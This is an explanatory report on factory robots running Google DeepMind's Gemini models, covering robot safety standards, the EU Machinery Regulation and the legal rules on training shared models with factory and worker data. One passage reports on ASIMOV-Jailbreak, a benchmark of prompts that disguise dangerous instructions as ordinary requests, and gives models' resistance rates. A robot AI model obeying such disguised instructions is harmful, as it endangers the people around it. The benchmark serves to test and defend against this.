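The separation also helps the data loop. If the scanner, speed limit and force limit work the same way whatever the VLA does, DeepMind can retrain the VLA without anyone having to redesign them. But the layers aren't completely independent. Suppose a retrained model picks faster by holding a bracket with its sharp edge facing outwards. The arm stays within its speed and force limits, but contact with a person is now more dangerous, and the safety controller has no information about the edge.

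Walking robots are even harder to stop safely. Cutting the power usually stops an arm bolted to a bench safely, but a humanoid that needs its motors to balance may fall on someone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance.

Harmful instructions are another hazard. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous instructions as ordinary requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and ER 2 only 82%. 凤凰网 points out that the higher score belongs to Argon, not the new VLA. A kitting robot that takes orders from the plant's production software has little exposure to such prompts as long as nobody can tamper with the software, but a humanoid that takes spoken instructions from anyone nearby has much more.

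### What the rules require when software changes

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, parts, fixtures and surroundings. The company that installs the robot has to assess the risks of the particular job, reduce them and check that the protective measures work. The 2025 edition describes the requirements for safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The United States has updated its own version, and Design World (2025) called that the biggest such update in a decade.

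The standard doesn't appear to set a special procedure for retrained AI models, but its general logic still applies. If an update changes the robot's speed, reach, grip or task in a way the original risk assessment didn't cover, the assessment is out of date. If the update only makes the robot better at finding brackets, within the same limits, most of the earlier safety work should still be valid.

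The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) addresses software more directly. Under its corrected text, it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Both Mercedes-Benz plants are in the EU, as are Agile Robots' own factories near Munich and in Kaufbeuren.

Under the regulation, even a purely digital change to a machine already in use can count as a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either additional guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected part, or for the whole machine if the change affects the safety of the whole, and must reassess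 its conformity.

A routine update to a bracket-picking model would probably not meet that definition, especially if Agile Robots had planned for updates from the start. But the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behavior changes in the intended way, so Agile Robots would have to consider later versions of the model before it sold the robot.

The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs a safety function, requiring an independent body to assess any such system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Lawyers could argue over whether that phrase covers a model that changes only when DeepMind sends a new version. A manufacturer can avoid most of the argument by leaving safety functions to conventional controllers, which engineers would recommend anyway.

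Manufacturers must also ensure that the machine can log each installed version of its safety software and keep that log for five years after each upload. The requirement does not cover every VLA update, but a company that logs those too will find it much easier to investigate an accident.

One requirement that directly affects the flywheel is that the control system of a machine with self-evolving behavior must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Agile Robots hopes that better models will widen what its robots can do. A robot that gets better at picking the same brackets from the same bins stays within that space. If it learns to fetch brackets from a shelf across the aisle, the manufacturer has to define and assess the new task before the robot does it, however reliable the robot is.

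## Who decides whether factory data may be used for training?

In the EU, the factory largely decides, because Agile Robots needs a contract with it before using most of the data from a robot working there. The contract must also cover passing the data to Google DeepMind. If workers appear in the recordings, data protection law applies too. In Germany, the works council, which represents a plant's employees, has a say over the cameras.

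It isn't public what customers have agreed to, and Agile Robots did not mention their consent in the March announcement.

### The factory's contract

The contract rules come from the European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025. The Act gives rights to the "user" of a connected machine, meaning whoever owns, rents or leases it, normally the factory. The "data holder" is the company that controls access to the machine's data, usually its maker. DeepMind would normally be a third party.

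Under Article 4(13) of the Data Act, a data holder may use non-personal data from the machine only "on the basis of a contract with the user". The contract must make the purposes clear. These can include improving the machine or developing new products, so training a VLA on recordings of a robot picking up brackets could qualify. According to *Data Act and Physical AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, a robot maker needs an explicit agreement with each customer before feeding that customer's data into a shared model.

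The requirement also covers machines that customers bought before the Act applied, according to the European Commission's non-binding guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026). Being able to connect to its 20,000 installations therefore doesn't entitle Agile Robots to train on their data. It would have to check the existing contracts and amend those that don't allow this use. The Commission makes an exception for makers that can't identify a machine's user despite reasonable efforts, but Agile Robots can presumably identify the users of whole production lines it installed.

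Even with a contract, the data holder may not use the data to learn about the factory's finances, assets or production methods in a way that could undermine the factory's commercial position. The European Union gives the example of using such knowledge against the user in negotiations. If Agile Robots saw from its recordings that a plant had doubled its output and now depended on the robots, it could not use that knowledge to raise the price of a service contract.

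Training a shared model is harder to judge. Suppose a plant discovers that tapping the bin separates oily brackets, and a VLA trained on its recordings learns to do the same for a competitor. The plant could argue that Agile Robots had used its production method against it, while Agile Robots could argue that separating brackets is a general skill. CMS concludes that a shared model must not harm the customer, but it is unclear which uses a court would consider harmful. Even with the factory's permission, such training may still be prohibited, because this part of Article 4(13) contains no exception for permission.

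Some of the robots running Gemini may fall outside these rules. The Act excludes prototypes, so when a pre-production robot is on trial, who may use the non-personal data would depend largely on the trial contract. In its own factory, Agile Robots has no outside customer to ask for permission. Robots the company builds for export to China, for example, are also outside the Act, though other laws may apply there.

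### Agile Robots' standard terms

Agile Robots' published sales terms, the *General Terms and Conditions* dated June 2024, contain no clause on training with customers' data and don't appear to permit it. Each side may use the other's confidential information only to perform the contract or exercise rights under it, and generally may not share it with third parties until ten years after the contract ends. Confidential information includes technical data that the two sides exchange in connection with the contract, which could well cover recordings of a customer's parts.

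An individual contract overrides these terms, so a customer with Gemini robots may have agreed to different terms. Agile Robots can also amend the terms, and an existing customer who doesn't object within a month accepts the new version. But a customer's silence would be a weak basis for permission to train on its data, because under the Data Act's recitals a change to the contract should depend on the user's "informed agreement".

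Before a company provides a digital service for a connected machine, it must tell the customer whether it expects to use the data itself, for what purposes, and whether it intends to let third parties use the data. A customer using a Gemini robot could learn from this notice much of what the public announcement leaves unclear.

*Pre-Contractual Information* (2025), a notice published by Agile Robots' transport-robot subsidiary Idealworks, identifies Idealworks as the data holder for its robots and its AnyFleet system. *Data Access and Use Policy* (2026), from the robot software company Wandelbots, covers data on machines, robot programs and other equipment, and sets out the rights of both sides to use and share it.

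### How the data can reach DeepMind

Article 4(14) prohibits a data holder from giving non-personal data from the machine to third parties except to fulfill its contract with the user. Letting Agile Robots use a factory's recordings to improve its own software doesn't automatically allow it to send them to DeepMind. The factory has to agree to that too, and Agile Robots may have to bind DeepMind by contract not to pass the data on.

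DeepMind could also make its own contract with the factory. The European Commission treats a digital service as a "related service" if it exchanges data with the machine in both directions and affects how the machine behaves. An ER model that runs on Google's servers, receives camera images and sends back instructions seems to fit. Its provider would need a contract with the factory and would become a data holder, subject to the same limits on using the data as Agile Robots. If the VLA runs entirely on the robot and sends nothing to Google, DeepMind is more like a parts supplier that gets data only through the robot's maker.

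The Data Act blocks one way for DeepMind to obtain factory data. A user can normally tell the data holder to send a machine's data to a third party of the user's choice, but Article 5(3) excludes "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that the EU has designated for special rules under its Digital Markets Act. DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is one of them. *Regulating Data* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists Google as a designated gatekeeper.

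A factory therefore can't use this right to make Agile Robots hand recordings to DeepMind. Alphabet may not pay or persuade the factory to try, and it may not accept data that the factory obtained by request from Agile Robots. The EU reasons that gatekeepers already have an unrivaled ability to acquire data, and that including them would reduce the benefit to smaller companies.

The European Union states in the recitals that gatekeepers may still obtain the same data "through other lawful means" and that the exclusion does not affect their voluntary agreements with data holders. The factory can therefore agree by contract that Agile Robots will share recordings with DeepMind. The rule is less clear when a factory can download recordings directly from the robot, because Article 5(3) refers only to data that the user obtained by request.

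Under the factory's statutory right, a carmaker could tell Agile Robots to send the recordings to an EU-based AI developer that isn't a gatekeeper. The developer could probably use them to build a rival control model, but not a competing robot. This gives the carmaker some bargaining power over Agile Robots and DeepMind.

### Camera images and trained models

The factory's rights under the Data Act don't extend to "content", such as films and photographs. The Commission's guidance distinguishes between images made for people to look at and images from a camera that works as a sensor, such as one that triggers a car's emergency brakes. A robot's camera images of a parts bin are much more like the second kind, so the Act probably covers them. CMS is more cautious about heavily processed material, such as a finished 3D map of the surroundings.

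| Data from the robot | Do the factory's rights apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions, speeds and forces | Yes | They are sensor measurements |
| Camera images of parts | Probably | The camera works as a sensor |
| Images that the robot processes and immediately discards | Generally not | Nobody can retrieve them |
| Progress scores from the developer's own model | Probably not | They are derived from the original data |
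| Parameters of the trained VLA | Probably not | CMS considers it very unlikely that they count as data |

If CMS is right about the parameters, a factory whose recordings improved a VLA has no right under the Act to a copy of the model. If the factory wanted a share of the model's value, it would have to negotiate for that in the contract.

Withdrawing permission later would also have a limited effect. Agile Robots and DeepMind could delete the recordings, but the model would keep what it had learned from them. To remove that influence, DeepMind could retrain an earlier base model without the plant's data. Training for π∗0.6 already restarts from the base model in each round, so leaving out one plant would add little work if every recording were labeled with its source.

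The EU has not yet changed these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Industry groups didn't expect the European Parliament to adopt its position before early 2027. Simmons & Simmons identifies the main disputes in the Data Act negotiations as trade secrets and switching between cloud providers, not the contract requirement or the gatekeeper rule.

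### What the factory gains and risks

On the earlier assumptions, raising a robot's success rate from 96% to 99% saves a worker about 58 minutes per robot in each shift. The plant has a good reason to share its own recordings if they produce that improvement.

The factory can also ask for payment. The Data Act allows users to receive compensation for their data, which could be a discount, early access to new models or a period of exclusive use. CMS cites Shift, a start-up that cleans New York apartments for free so that it can record the work as training data for household robots. Shift particularly wants very dirty or untidy apartments because they provide the most useful data. Similarly, data from a plant with awkward parts and frequent jams may be worth more than data from one that runs smoothly.

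Those recordings can also reveal a lot about the plant. Images may show a part for a car that isn't on sale yet. The robot's motions show the order of assembly. If each kit is for one car, the timestamps reveal how many cars the plant builds an hour and when the line stops. Recordings of failures are among the most useful for training, but they also show which suppliers deliver bad parts.

A competitor that uses the shared vision-language-action (VLA) model won't see another company's factory recordings directly, because the model outputs movements, not images. The confidentiality risk comes mainly from whoever can view the recordings. The model also creates a competitive risk, because it may give a rival's robots a skill without the months of failed attempts that went into learning it.

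Each factory has a reason to withhold its own data and let others contribute. If twenty plants share data equally and one stops, the shared model loses only a twentieth of its data, while that plant avoids all the risk of sharing. But the training data may lack that plant's unusual parts and faults. Sharing therefore makes the most sense for a plant whose problems are unlike everyone else's, though its recordings may also reveal the most.

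Agile Robots could respond by making data sharing a condition of sale. A term imposed without negotiation would not bind the customer if it grossly deviated from good commercial practice. A small parts supplier is more likely to need that protection than Audi, which can negotiate its own terms.

The Data Act's trade-secret rules give the factory limited help because they mainly cover cases where a user requests data that could reveal someone else's secrets, such as details of Agile Robots' controller. The data holder can insist on confidentiality measures and withhold the data if the user doesn't follow them. In exceptional cases, it can refuse the request altogether if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. The omnibus could also allow refusal where there is a high risk of secrets leaking to companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection.

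A factory protects its secrets mainly by refusing permission or setting conditions. EU trade-secret law covers only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A plant that shared recordings without confidentiality terms could therefore weaken its claim if a competitor later obtained them.

### Workers in the images

A robot working near people will often record them. An image of a recognizable face is personal data, and so is a log showing how a particular operator responded to each failure. A robot that needed help 38 times a shift, as in the earlier example, would give the employer 38 measurements per shift of how quickly the operator responded.

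Permission to use personal data from a factory depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the Data Act, and the GDPR takes priority if the two laws conflict. The GDPR also applies to datasets in which personal and other data can't be separated, such as video of an operator's hands moving a bracket.

Under the GDPR, a factory that records its workers needs a legal basis and has to tell them what the recordings are for. If Agile Robots and DeepMind decide how to use the data, they would each have to show that they comply too. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. The companies would more likely claim a legitimate interest, which they would have to weigh against the workers' interests. This claim is easier to justify for a short clip that shows why a robot dropped a bracket than for years of footage in another company's training data.

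The omnibus may loosen these rules. Member states want to allow AI training on personal data, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. They would still keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to a summary on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

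German employers also need the works council's agreement before they introduce equipment to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts apply this rule to any equipment capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A robot that films its surroundings and logs interventions would almost certainly fall under the rule. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The works council can also call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

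At Audi's plant in Ingolstadt, for example, the works council could demand that the cameras cover only the bins, that Audi delete footage of people within days, and that managers not use the intervention logs to judge staff. It would probably also raise the issue of job security, since an operator who corrects a robot helps train a machine that may take over more of the work. Its say over monitoring equipment gives the council a strong negotiating position, though not a veto over automation.

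### Sending less data off the site

A factory can reduce these risks by limiting which data leaves the building. Neither partner appears to have published a test of how much those limits would lower a Gemini model's performance, but other robot experiments and some arithmetic give a rough idea.

On-site filtering is the simplest measure. Sending only the most useful 1% of a robot's video would reduce the data sent from the 110 gigabytes a day estimated earlier to 1.1. But the filter may discard the hardest cases, as the library robot's researchers suspected theirs did. Filtering also protects confidentiality less than the reduction in volume would suggest, because the remaining 1% would mostly show the plant's problems.

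Blurring faces should do little harm to training, since a robot doesn't need to recognize anyone to pick up a bracket. Blurring hands would do more harm, because a recording of a person freeing a jammed part would lose the useful movement. Blurring the part itself would make the recording nearly useless for learning to grip it. Blurring also has a limited legal effect. A colleague may still recognize a worker from the shift and station, and the European Commission takes the view that anonymizing data does not by itself end the factory's rights to it under the Data Act.

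Another option is to post-train the model at the plant and keep the recordings there. Google DeepMind's compact VLA would suit this because it runs on the robot and needs few examples to adapt, although DeepMind would have to let the plant train it on the plant's computers. A few examples wouldn't make the robot reliable enough for production, however, so the plant would have to collect much more data on its own.

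Keeping each plant's data separate could also make its robots perform worse. In AGIBOT's phone-packing experiment, the 16-robot fleet ended up failing about eight times as often as the 96-robot fleet. Six plants with 16 robots each could face a similar gap if each trained only on its own data instead of pooling it, though collecting data for longer might close the gap.

Federated learning is a compromise between the two. Each plant trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which DeepMind would combine into a shared model. DeepMind hasn't published the size of its VLAs, but a full update for a model with 3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would be 6 gigabytes. That is far less than a day of unfiltered video from one robot, but more than five times the size of the filtered clips. Sending changes to only part of the model would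 make the update smaller.

Federated learning also makes mistakes harder to find. If a plant's success labels are wrong, engineers at DeepMind can't watch the recordings to find out why the plant's parameter updates made the model worse. The updates can also leak information, and in some circumstances an attacker can reconstruct training images from them. The factory would still want a contract covering the updates, because they contain what the model learned from the factory's work even if they don't count as data under the Act.

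If engineers can reproduce a fault in the laboratory, the plant could send DeepMind sample parts, such as oily brackets, and a description of the problem instead of recordings. This would reveal the part but not the production line, the workers or the output. Sending parts wouldn't help with a fault that nobody at the plant understands, because engineers would need the recordings to work out what to reproduce.
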